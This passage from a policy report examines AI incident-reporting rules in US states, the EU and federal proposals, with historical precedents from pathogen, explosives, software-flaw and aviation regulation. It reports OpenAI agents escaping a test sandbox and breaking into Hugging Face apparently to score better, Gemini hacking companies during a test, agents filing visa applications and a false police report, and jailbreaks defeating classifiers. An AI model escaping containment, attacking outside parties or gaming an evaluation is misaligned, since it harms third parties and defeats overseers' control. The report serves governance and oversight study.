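The extortion case falls far short of the American threshold of $1 billion, and so do real cases. The criminal who attacked 17 organisations with Claude Code in 2025 usually demanded no more than $500,000. If all 17 had paid that much, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the threshold. Repair costs would add to this, but they would have to be more than a hundred times the ransoms to reach $1 billion.

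The worst flaw in the state definition is that a developer need not report stolen weights until someone has died or been injured. By then, the developer may not know that its model was involved. A government would want to know about the theft before anyone used the model, while police might still find the thieves and possible targets could prepare. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, would require developers to report the theft of a model even if no harm has followed.

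Most blocked misuse, such as a case that ends with a banned user, falls outside all four laws because a safeguard that works prevents the harm that would have triggered a report. The exceptions are cases in which the provider steps in late. Anthropic closed the French-speaking hacktivist's access only after break-ins at 14 or more organisations, and the stolen political data might have made that case reportable in Europe. By contrast, the published facts of Anthropic's five biology cases would not have required a report under any of the laws. No provider publishes its total of blocked misuse, so nobody can say what percentage falls outside the definitions.

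Reporting every suspicious request would expose innocent users to official attention, but a law could ask for totals instead. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies send periodic reports with anonymised, combined figures, and keeping rapid reports for the most severe events. For example, a provider might state each quarter how many accounts it had banned for seeking help with biological weapons, and how many of those had already received a dangerous answer. This would largely meet the Frontier Model Forum's objection about volume and give governments a count of attempts, which they now lack, though it would miss those that went undetected.

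Misuse of downloaded models needs a different remedy, because the developer has nothing to report. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reporting should extend to every company in the chain that deploys a model. They also criticise New York for using computing power to decide which models are covered, since smaller models are becoming more capable. They cite a June 2026 demonstration at the University of Toronto that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. If a criminal did the same with a model below 10²⁶ operations, the state laws would not require a report, whatever the damage.

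### The Hugging Face breach

An incident in July 2026 tested these definitions. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, using GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. Arnold and Llerena write that the researchers had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity and had confined the agents to a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents used a previously unknown flaw to escape and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets, apparently to do better on the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI said that its agents were responsible.

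This was a control incident because, as far as anyone knows, no person told the agents to leave the test or attack another company, though OpenAI had asked them to attack targets inside it. The incident shows little about misuse of the released product, which had its classifiers switched on. But it is good evidence about reporting law, because some of the most capable models seriously attacked an outside company, and the attack still might not have qualified as a reportable incident.

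Only California's law was in force at the time, but Arnold and Llerena test the breach against the definition that all three states share. Nobody was killed or injured, and the financial damage was limited, which rules out every category except deception by the model. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear from the public facts whether they had tried to hide this or had merely used every means they could find. The exclusion for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to bring out hacking skill, not deception of its own staff or an attack on a real company. The hardest requirement to meet is that the breach demonstrated a materially increased risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses, since it caused neither.

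Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Their main objection is that the law makes reporting depend on facts a company often cannot know until somebody has investigated, such as whether a model was deceptive or what an incident implies about future risk, even though the report might be what starts the investigation. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and cyberattacks, or expose a failure of safety or security. That test would also cover many cases of misuse, such as a jailbreak that defeated a safeguard the developer had thought sound. But it is vaguer than a count of deaths, so a regulator would have to define "unexpected" and "advanced".

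According to Fischer and Presta, no known case of an agent breaking out had clearly met the state definition by the end of November. Without a clear duty to report, companies decided when to disclose incidents. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. OpenAI notified the Australian government late, through a general public inbox.

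OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, the first regulator to take it up. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Whether OpenAI had to report the breach is disputed. Fischer and Presta note that it arguably falls outside the EU AI Act's definition of a reportable incident, since it caused no death, injury or serious harm to property, did not disrupt critical infrastructure, and did not infringe fundamental rights. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

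Whether OpenAI had a duty to report depends largely on how far the Commission can rely on its own guidance about cybersecurity breaches. If it had no such duty, a thin report probably could not break Article 55's reporting rule, although the Office might still find fault under other parts of the Act. The outcome will also affect whether providers must report misuse. If a serious break-in is enough by itself to require a report, the duty could extend to attacks that criminals carry out with hosted models, as in the invented extortion case. If the break-in must also lead to one of the four harms, providers will have a strong argument for not reporting attacks that they or the victims stopped in time.

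### The federal gap

No US federal law specifically regulates companies that develop highly capable AI. In September 2026 CNA, a Singaporean news channel, reported that these companies had no broad duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. Older laws apply to some incidents because of their consequences. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data, and federal rules add duties in industries such as healthcare and finance.

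In the invented extortion case, these duties would fall mainly on the retailers, who may not know that the gang used AI. The AI provider knows, but it has had no breach of its own systems. The government could therefore receive twelve reports of data theft without learning that the same model had helped with all of them.

Proposals before Congress in September included a bill that would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by AI systems, such as attempts to evade human oversight. A Senate proposal would create a duty of care and let the Secretary of Commerce ask companies for evidence of their precautions. As CNA describes them, the bill covers control incidents and the Senate proposal covers precautions, so neither would clearly require companies to report misuse they had blocked.

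The White House may act sooner. Its Super Intelligence Force must send recommendations to the president within 120 days of 4 October 2026, or by about 1 February 2027. In October the task force assigned Emil Michael, its vice chair and the Defense Department's technology lead, to design a reporting process. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, said on 17 October that incident reporting was a central priority. He cited the visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted as a reason to consider making reporting mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

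The administration has given mixed signals on whether the process will bind anyone. When the task force began work, Clayton's office spoke of voluntary standards rather than mandatory restrictions, according to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and a false report of a killing that its model had sent to Philadelphia police, the task force said that notifying the authorities and repairing the damage were not optional. But it did not say what would happen to a company that reported late, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. Companies that want the White House's goodwill may well comply, but the statement does not create an offence or a fine.

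The task force met on 12 November 2026, and Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* mentions no definition, deadline or penalty. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts.

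The plan could cover misuse that the states leave out, since the task force is also looking at jailbreaks. At the November meeting, members also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Reports from victims could reveal attacks carried out with any model, including a downloaded one, although victims will often be unable to tell whether the attacker used AI. It was uncertain how such reports would be protected, because a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about digital threats was due to expire in December.

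A federal process might also replace reports to the states. Each state law lets developers follow a federal law or guidance document instead, if the state decides that the federal reporting requirements are equivalent or stricter. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept a federal scheme only if it included independent audits. The definition that Michael's process adopts could therefore also affect what developers report under state law.

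### Sharing between companies

Companies currently share news of blocked misuse mainly through a private channel, the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement of March 2025. The agreement covers weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities, whether or not they have caused harm. The Forum distinguishes this sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions, from incident reporting, in which a specific event obliges a company to notify an authority.

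Members could share all three invented cases through this channel. A member could describe the gang's methods, warn that its own weights had been stolen, or identify the banned user as a possible threat. In the real biology case, an operator moved to a competitor's model within days of Anthropic's bans. Such a warning might have helped there if the competitor was a member and acted on it.

Forum members may use the information they receive only for nine listed safety and security purposes, including improving safeguards, testing models, preparing for incidents and building profiles of attackers. The list does not include passing the information to governments, which the Forum says it is still exploring. The arrangement can therefore help one company block a user whom another has caught, but it does not give regulators the evidence to write a standard for all companies.

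The Forum worries that reporting duties would discourage companies from sharing information with one another. A legislature could address this by protecting what companies share, while still requiring them to report the most serious events separately to the government.

The Forum has published little about how members use the agreement. It mentions practical resources for dealing with misuse but gives no example of a warning that helped stop an attacker. Outsiders cannot tell whether members exchange warnings every day or a few times a year. A user banned by all six pilot members could still turn to xAI or a Chinese developer, neither of which would have received the warning through this channel.

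## How would an incident report become a standard?

A report to a government improves safeguards only if someone works out why a safeguard failed and can make developers fix it. The American state laws mostly require only the report. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) describes a fuller system for the United States. A developer would make written commitments before releasing a model and report any event that cast doubt on what it had written. A government agency could then investigate the event and order changes across the industry.

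### Claims made before release

Each developer of a frontier model would write a "national security case" before releasing it to the public, a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk to national security. The case starts from a broad claim, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber threat. Narrower claims support the broad one, such as that the model cannot help a technically able person without cybersecurity training to find and exploit weaknesses in realistic systems. Test results support the narrower claims. For example, the developer might show that novices who use the model do no better than novices working alone.

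An incident is any event that weakens a claim in the case. Suppose a developer has claimed that its model cannot meaningfully help such a person attack critical infrastructure, and then finds the model guiding a user through an attack on the electricity grid. The claim is false, so the developer must report the event even if the attack causes no outage. The laws of California, New York and Illinois would probably not require a report if nobody was hurt.

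Ortega prefers this test to the OECD's, which defines a serious AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to death, serious damage or similar harm. A company's response team that discovers a planned attack on a water treatment plant may have no water engineer on call to judge what the attack could plausibly do. If a case has already been written, the team can compare the event with the claims in it. Ortega concedes that some events will still be hard to classify.

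The developer would have to notify the agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering the incident. The developer could report by emergency phone line or on a short form covering what happened, its effects and the developer's response. The agency would then coordinate any emergency response, for example by bringing in electricity companies if an attack had cut off power.

Once the danger had passed, the agency could use two further powers. An "intelligence-gathering authority" would let it examine the developer's documents and the model itself to find the cause. A "security-strengthening authority" would let it require changes from all relevant providers, including those that had no part in the incident. This second power would turn a report into a standard, because without it the developer that reported would repair its own safeguard while a competitor's model kept the same weakness.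 Ortega takes both powers from the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

### A phishing attack on the grid

Ortega illustrates the system with a hypothetical case of spear phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive messages tailored to particular people. A developer has released a model that it admits could help with a cyberattack, so its national security case depends on the claim that the model's safeguards will withstand attempts to bypass them. Someone bypasses them and uses the model to prepare a spear phishing attack on electricity grid employees, presumably to bring the grid down.

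The developer discovers the activity and checks the requests against its case. The claim about safeguards no longer looks sound, so the activity counts as an incident. Six hours after the discovery, the developer phones the agency to describe the attack, explain how it has cut off the attacker's access and pass on what it knows about the attacker's identity and plans. The agency warns the grid operator, confirms that the attack has not yet happened and gives the attacker's details to the police.

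Twenty days after the first report, the agency begins to look for the cause. It obtains the full record of the attacker's exchanges with the model and finds that a new jailbreak had defeated the model's classifier. The agency's staff use their access to the model to work out which parts of the attacker's input made the jailbreak work. They also notice that the developer had never tested the model for spear phishing, because it had not foreseen that threat in its case.

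The agency then orders the developer, and every other provider that does not test for spear phishing, to amend their cases to cover it. The agency also builds a set of test tasks from inputs that would have defeated the same classifier, and requires providers to run them before they release a model.

Ortega's claim that similar attacks on critical infrastructure are prevented from then on seems too hopeful. Tests built from one classifier's failures will show whether another classifier shares them, but they may miss weaknesses that only the other one has, and attackers will keep looking for new methods. A more modest, defensible claim is that a method that worked once would be harder to use against the next model. In the example, the agency changes what developers must examine and test, but it does not order tiered access to the model's cyber abilities, though it might have the power to do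 so.

### What the definition leaves open

If a developer must report every event that weakens one of its claims, it has a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. If a novice then used the model to make malware, the event would weaken the broad claim even if the case never mentioned malware. But broad claims remove some of the clarity that made the definition appealing. A response team may find it as hard to judge whether an event makes a risk "unacceptable" as whether it could "plausibly" cause harm.

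Companies use gaps of this kind. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, cites a study of American laws that require companies to report data breaches. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

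A developer could also avoid having to report misuse by not looking for it. The 24-hour reporting period starts when the developer discovers the misuse, and Ortega does not specify how actively a developer must search its records. Any agency that ran such a system would therefore need to set a minimum standard for monitoring.

Ortega also does not say how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim. Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards stop at least 99 per cent of dangerous requests. If staff examine 100 such requests and find that one got through, the result is consistent with the claim. If five got through, the claim is doubtful, because safeguards that good would let through five or more only about three times in a thousand. This calculation assumes that the requests are independent, which is wrong once somebody has found a jailbreak that works almost every time. A single success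 may then matter more than a low average failure rate. One company might report every dangerous answer while another waited for statistical proof, and both could say they were following the rule.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) studies the rules for deciding when an incident needs a wider response. It notes that no earlier work had checked whether such rules work reliably on real incidents, and it finds that current frameworks systematically miss events.

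Ortega leaves open-weight models for later research, but suggests that whoever hosts one might have to report incidents. This would cover a company that runs the model for customers, but not a criminal who runs a private copy. The proposal applies only to models that a developer has released to the public, though Ortega thinks developers could in principle write cases for internal use too. As it stands, the theft of an unreleased model would not weaken any claim, because the developer would not yet have had to make one.

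Finally, the agency in the example is capable enough to diagnose a new jailbreak and turn it into tests for a whole industry. Ortega does not examine whether a government could do this, but notes that the developers could contribute their expertise. The agency would need their help, at least at first. However, the company under investigation would benefit from a finding that blames one unusual input rather than its general approach. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a separate investigation agency that would look for root causes and recommend changes. This agency would have less reason than a regulator to defend the existing rules, but it would need the same scarce experts.

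### Voluntary reports and early warnings

A government could try to get reports without requiring them. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that Congress set up a voluntary reporting hub, probably at NIST. Companies, researchers, employees and the public could report accidents, misuse, security breaches and dangerous capabilities. The form would ask whether someone had misused the system on purpose, but would require as few answers as possible. People could reveal their identity to the hub's staff alone, and the law would protect employees from retaliation.

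Companies that contributed might get earlier or fuller access to other contributors' data. Croxton and colleagues estimate the cost at $10 million to $25 million a year. They expect agencies to use the results, where necessary, to write standards that keep dangerous capabilities from non-state actors. The hub could not enforce such a standard. They chose NIST partly because it has no enforcement role, so companies have less to fear from talking to it.

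Voluntary systems can fail because too few companies join. Wei and Heim describe a confidential system for reporting close calls on American railways that attracted only 23 of 800 companies, though it was modelled on a successful one in aviation. AI developers may be no more willing to join, since they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Those with the weakest safeguards might report least to a voluntary hub because they would have the most to hide.

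*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes early reporting, before any incident, of AI capabilities that pose serious risks to public safety or security. Defenders could use many of these capabilities too. The developer, contracted tester or independent researcher who finds one would report it to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass important reports to organisations that can reduce the danger, from federal agencies to companies that synthesise DNA.

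In one of their scenarios, a developer discovers partway through training that a model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure without help. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA confirms the result and takes it to the National Security Council, while the developer tightens its own security. Federal agencies and the developer then use the model to find and repair flaws across several industries. A year later a hostile state builds a comparable model, but its attacks do little damage.

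This approach has an advantage over Ortega's because a repaired power station is safer against any attacker using any model, including a downloaded one. But a capability report cannot show how a criminal will get around a safeguard, since nobody has yet tried. It may also lead to expensive precautions against a skill that attackers never find useful.

The Frontier Model Forum points out that developers can already brief the government about a new capability. O'Brien and colleagues found several reasons why they might not. Companies feared that officials would leak trade secrets, and they had no clear place to send voluntary reports. Even checking a dangerous result could be a crime, for example if a tester got a model to infer classified nuclear information. A 2023 executive order required some developers to report test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

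Wei and Heim's paper appeared in 2025, and the published 2026 version links it to both RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The paper sets out seven choices that the designer of any reporting system has to make, but does not recommend one system for every purpose. The table applies those choices to the three proposals.

| Design choice | National security cases | Voluntary hub | Early capability reports |
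|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Contain threats and force improvements | Learn from failures | Give defenders time to prepare |
| Who reports to whom | AI providers to a government agency | Anyone with relevant knowledge to NIST | Developers, testers and researchers to a government coordinator |
| Subject | Extreme threats to national security | AI harms and hazards of many kinds | Capabilities that could threaten public safety or security |
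| Stage | Harm, near misses and other events that weaken a claim | Actual and plausible harm | Before misuse, and ideally before release |
| Compulsion | Mandatory, within 24 hours | Voluntary | Mandatory and voluntary channels |
| Identity of the reporter | Known to the agency | Hidden from everyone but staff, if the reporter wishes | Known or protected, depending on the channel's design |
| What follows | Investigation and binding changes | Analysis, then possible guidance or rules | Checks, repairs and other countermeasures |

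Wei and Heim's main warning is that few reporting systems can both help an industry learn from its failures and hold companies responsible for them, because people are less candid with an organisation that may punish them. Ortega's agency would try to do both. It would need companies to report incidents frankly within a day, even though it might later require them to make expensive changes.

Separate reporting channels could ease this conflict. Developers would have to tell a regulator about severe harm and a short list of dangerous events, such as the theft of restricted weights. They could report other near misses in confidence to a body with no power to punish them. That body would pass on the technical lessons without naming the company, so the regulator could revise a standard even if it did not know whose safeguard had failed. This arrangement would be less complete than Ortega's, but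 it would probably produce better information about blocked misuse.

### Lawsuits and secrets

Under Ortega's system, the government would learn from a report that the developer's safety claim might be wrong, and a victim's lawyer would want to see that report. Wei and Heim found that fear of liability is among the most common reasons companies and individuals give for not reporting. In one survey they cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if courts could not obtain the report. Doctors' intentions are only a rough guide to what an AI company would do, but AI companies also employ lawyers to consider this risk. Some firms that fear litigation deliberately keep fewer records, which leaves investigators with less evidence.

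Legal protection is easiest to justify for near misses, because no injured person would lose a claim. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests protecting firms from liability, or giving them credit for good faith, when they disclose such events. For incidents with victims, full immunity would deny those victims compensation and weaken the developer's reason to be careful. A legislature could instead bar courts from using the report but let them use the underlying records. It would also have to require developers to keep those records, or the protection would reward companies that wrote nothing down.

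There is some evidence that compulsory reporting makes companies more careful. Wei and Heim cite a finding that complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1 per cent when states required companies to report cybersecurity incidents to attorneys general. Compulsory reporting can also be combined with lenient treatment. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to a European aviation regulation that makes some reports compulsory but removes identifying details and does not punish honest mistakes.

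A good report of misuse may explain how to repeat it, so some details may need to stay secret. Software companies often withhold details of a flaw until they have fixed it, but AI developers may never reach a point where publication is safe. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* observes that AI failures are probabilistic and hard to remove from the model itself. An attempt at misuse that fails may succeed after small changes to the input.

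Ortega's new tests are useful only if they resemble inputs that defeated a real safeguard and every provider can run them. Anyone who stole the tests would therefore have a set of promising attacks. The agency could reduce this risk by keeping the tests to itself and running them on each provider's model, but it would need even more technical staff.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests varying the detail in a report depending on whether it is for the public, for researchers who need to reproduce the failure, or for a court. For misuse, the agency might see the full exchange, other developers might learn enough to check their own safeguards, and the public might see only the type of incident and the number of cases. Even broad categories can identify a company. If only one large developer had its weights stolen that year, anyone who follows the industry would recognize it from an entry for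 "theft of weights".

Too much secrecy also creates risks. O'Brien and colleagues warn that researchers without a trusted way to report a dangerous finding may publish it prematurely and alert attackers. Developers also cannot fix a weakness they never hear about. The useful compromise is to share details quickly with the few people who can act on them and to tell the public enough to judge whether those people acted.

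### Who can change a standard now?

No US body has all the powers in Ortega's proposal. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that replaced the US AI Safety Institute, could do much of the technical work. It tests models by agreement with developers and helps write guidance, which NIST can revise without waiting for Congress. But CAISI cannot make a developer hand over the record of an attack, and its guidance is voluntary.

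The White House issued an executive order on frontier AI in early June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) gives the order's title as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. An executive order can direct federal agencies and influence what the government buys, but a president needs statutory authority to fine a private developer.

Congress could supply that authority. In the same week as the order, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. Until a law passes, the administration has to rely on voluntary agreements, contracts and political pressure.

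California's SB 53 offers a limited way to make a lesson from an incident binding. It requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. If a developer strengthens its framework after an incident, the state can hold it to the new version, but the change binds only that developer. Developers also have a reason to promise little because they write the frameworks themselves, as they would write their own national security cases under Ortega's system.

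Large developers also send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. The legislature could learn of a recurring weakness from the office's yearly public summary of incidents. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers that the law covers. That review could bring in smaller models as they become more capable. It does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so only the legislature can remove the rule that stolen weights count as one only after someone has died or been injured.

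The European Commission has the strongest powers. Developers that sign its Code of Practice agree to explain the root cause of a serious incident and the steps they have taken. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), they must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict or withdraw the model.

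These powers are close to Ortega's, except that the Commission's orders apply only to the provider concerned. To apply the lesson to all providers, the Commission would have to change the code or the wider rules. Even then, a company can decline to sign the code and try to show that it complies in another way. The AI Office's investigation of the Hugging Face breach may show how willing the office is to use its powers, though the breach was a control incident, not misuse.

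Reported misuse has changed what individual companies do. After the extortion campaign against 17 organisations in 2025, Anthropic started work on a classifier for similar activity. This improved Anthropic's defences but did not require other companies to do the same. The federal guidance of October 2026 applies more widely, but it deals with control incidents rather than misuse. So does the Australian government's review of the breach at its benefits agency.

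It is not yet clear whether any government or industry standard has changed because of a reported misuse incident. Finding out would require tracing a report through an investigation to a revised text. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets out criteria for rating countries' reporting systems, including whether officials have published records of how they received or handled specific incidents since 2024. Such tracing is difficult under the American state laws because they keep reports secret. A state could tighten a rule after a serious case of misuse without the public learning which case prompted it.

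## What happened when earlier attacks and accidents led to new restrictions?

For decades, governments have responded to attacks and accidents by restricting who may handle a material or do a job. Ortega uses such precedents to show that agencies in other fields already have the powers he wants for AI, but does not examine whether their rules prevented further harm. There is little evidence on whether they did, even for rules more than ten years old.

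### Dangerous pathogens

The first US limits on who could obtain dangerous human pathogens came after a man with ties to a white supremacist group got one by fraud from a legitimate supplier in 1995. The supplier's staff became suspicious and alerted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and police recovered the vials unopened. Morse (2015), who worked at CDC and helped lead the committee that designed the response, recalls in *Pathogen Security* that no law then stopped anyone from acquiring the pathogen. Congress passed a law within a year, and from April 1997 laboratories had to register with CDC if they shipped or received a listed pathogen or toxin.

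In autumn 2001 someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail, causing 22 cases of anthrax and five deaths. The FBI asked CDC for a list of every laboratory that held the strain used. CDC's list was probably incomplete, because laboratories that had kept the pathogen but had not shipped or received it since 1997 had never had to register.

Congress closed this gap with two laws. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred several groups of people from possessing the listed agents. These groups included fugitives, people convicted of serious crimes, unlawful drug users, and, unless they were permanent residents, nationals of states the US government considered sponsors of terrorism. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of June 2002 made laboratories register possession and use as well as transfers. It also required a government security check on everyone who needed access. By the end of 2012,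 more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people had approval.

Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of lost or released agents and none of theft. They also made 3,412 transfers, with one confirmed loss, of material that the FBI concluded a shipping facility had accidentally destroyed. Nobody kept a comparable count before the laws, so this good record cannot show that thefts fell. Morse adds that the rules are most useful for pathogens that no longer circulate in nature.

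The new laws also did little about the apparent source of the attack. Investigators concluded that the spores had presumably come from a federal laboratory, and a background check is a weak defence against an insider who has no criminal record. In July 2010, nearly nine years after the letters, an executive order called for special security standards for the most dangerous agents. Laboratories that hold them must now keep assessing whether their staff are suitable. A later investigation by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, found that the programme lacked independent oversight, according to The Scientist's *Report Security Lapses in Handling of Deadly Pathogens*.

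The best-known estimate of how much these laws hampered research comes from Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, PNAS). They counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002 and divided the counts by US research funding, taken from two databases of federal grants. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules did not cover. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) gives the results, and the last column is calculated from them.

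| Subject of research | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The cost of an anthrax paper rose from about $59,000 to $333,000. The control's cost rose too, so something other than the rules was pushing costs up. Dividing each pathogen's increase by the control's gives a ratio of roughly 3.7 for anthrax (5.7 ÷ 1.5) and about 1.5 for Ebola. These ratios better estimate the extra cost of working on a listed pathogen, but they still do not isolate the effect of the rules.

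The main problem is that research money surged just as the rules came in. According to The Scientist's *Bioterrorism Research*, Congress raised bioterrorism funding at one federal institute from $270 million in fiscal year 2002 to at least $1.5 billion the next year. New projects take years to produce papers, so papers per dollar would probably have fallen even without the new rules. The control cannot correct for this if the new money went mainly to listed pathogens. Dias and colleagues acknowledge they could not match funding to particular papers. Morse notes they also left out changes in the type of research and the rising price of animal studies.

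Other findings from the study suggest that the rules did not cripple the field. The number of papers per year rose, new researchers arrived, and work did not become concentrated in a few institutions, although authors left the field at a higher rate than before. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Grant reports that Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, said the laws had inhibited collaboration with foreign scientists. But joint papers with foreign authors increased for Ebola and fell only for anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, where the access rules should have mattered least.

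Researchers did describe burdens. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at a US Army laboratory, told Grant that new staff waited six to nine months for access to a high-containment laboratory. In 1998, she had waited about a month to enter a laboratory at the highest security level. The Army's own additional rules caused some of that delay. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40 per cent of researchers said they had spent research money on required security upgrades. Even so, 93 per cent of researchers in a later survey agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens. Pandora Report's *Opportunity Cost Case Studies BSAT Regulations and DURC Policies* (2018) found little, if any, quantitative data on burdens such as lost staff and abandoned research.

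### Chemicals used in homemade explosives

The men who bombed London's transport system in 2005 used homemade explosives. The European Union's first common limits on the chemicals used to make them, known as explosives precursors, did not take effect until September 2014. Attackers in Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016 still used homemade explosives. The EU then replaced its limits with a stricter law, Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021.

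Under the regulation, members of the public may not buy, possess or use certain chemicals above set concentrations. A country may license individuals to have some of these chemicals at higher concentrations after considering their legitimate need, possible alternatives and any criminal record. Professional users and farmers keep their access but must prove their identity and explain their trade and intended use. The rules therefore restrict hobbyists the most. The system resembles tiered access for AI, with the seller checking the customer and the state deciding who may qualify for an exception.

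Sellers, including online marketplaces, must also report suspicious transactions to the authorities within 24 hours. The duty covers attempted purchases, so a shop must report an attempt even if it refuses the sale. It also covers chemicals that the public may still buy freely. The AI laws of California, New York, Illinois and the EU impose no equivalent duty to report refused requests.

It is hard to say how many attacks the EU's limits have prevented. A fall in bombings could also result from better policing, or from attackers turning to knives and vehicles. The attacks of 2015 and 2016 show that the first limits did not stop every determined group, but not how many people gave up or got caught while trying to buy supplies. Reports of suspicious purchases could help answer that if governments published how many led to an investigation.

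### Software flaws that attackers already use

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, turns evidence of attacks into legal duties much faster. In November 2021 it issued a directive that created a catalogue of software flaws and ordered federal civilian agencies to repair them. To be added, a flaw needed a standard identification number, reliable evidence that attackers were using it, and a clear remedy such as an update from the software's maker. Agencies normally had two weeks to repair a newly identified flaw and six months for one identified before 2021.

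A serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, became public on 9 December 2021. CISA added the flaw to the catalogue the next day and required agencies to act by 24 December.

CISA could move this quickly because Congress had already given the executive branch power to issue binding cybersecurity directives to civilian agencies, and CISA had already set the criteria for adding a flaw to its list. It did not have to find the attacker or estimate the damage. It also did not need a new law for each attack, whereas the pathogen and explosives rules required new legislation.

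The directive also differs from the other restrictions because it puts the burden on potential victims rather than limiting access to a tool. Their staff have to install updates and sometimes disconnect a product they cannot repair. The directive is a downstream control, so it works whichever AI model the attacker used.

The directive binds only federal civilian agencies, so a hospital or a water company can ignore the deadlines. It also doesn't protect the first victims, because a flaw enters the catalogue only after someone has exploited it. CISA reported in 2023 that agencies repaired catalogued flaws faster than other flaws. That suggests the deadlines work, though the catalogue includes only flaws with a clear remedy, which may be easier to repair. Faster repair is also only indirect evidence of fewer break-ins.

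### Pilots' hours after the Colgan crash

On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop stalled as it approached Buffalo, New York, and crashed into a house. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one person on the ground. Congress ordered higher standards for airline pilots in 2010, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued the main rule in 2013. According to Ortega, the rule raised the minimum age for a first officer (the co-pilot) to 23, and the minimum flying experience from 190 hours to 1,500. Military pilots and graduates of aviation courses can qualify with fewer hours.

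Both Colgan pilots had more than 1,500 flight hours, so the rule's hours requirement would not have kept either of them off the aircraft if it had been in force that night. *DH8D, vicinity Buffalo NY USA, 2009*, a summary of the accident, gives 3,379 hours for the captain and 2,240 for the first officer.

The 1,500-hour rule might have delayed both pilots' careers. The captain had only 625 hours when Colgan hired him in 2005, according to Trescott's *Flight 3407 Crash Info*, so he would have needed 875 more. The first officer had 2,240 hours in total, but she flew 774 of them on this type of aircraft after joining the airline. She therefore had at most about 1,470 when she started and would have needed at least 30 more. But the captain had flown more than 2,700 hours since Colgan hired him, and he still reacted wrongly when the aircraft slowed down.

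The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes but cannot make rules. Its *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) concluded that the captain had responded incorrectly to the stick shaker, which shakes the controls to warn of a stall. He pulled the nose up instead of lowering it. Neither pilot had noticed the falling airspeed in time, although the instruments showed it.

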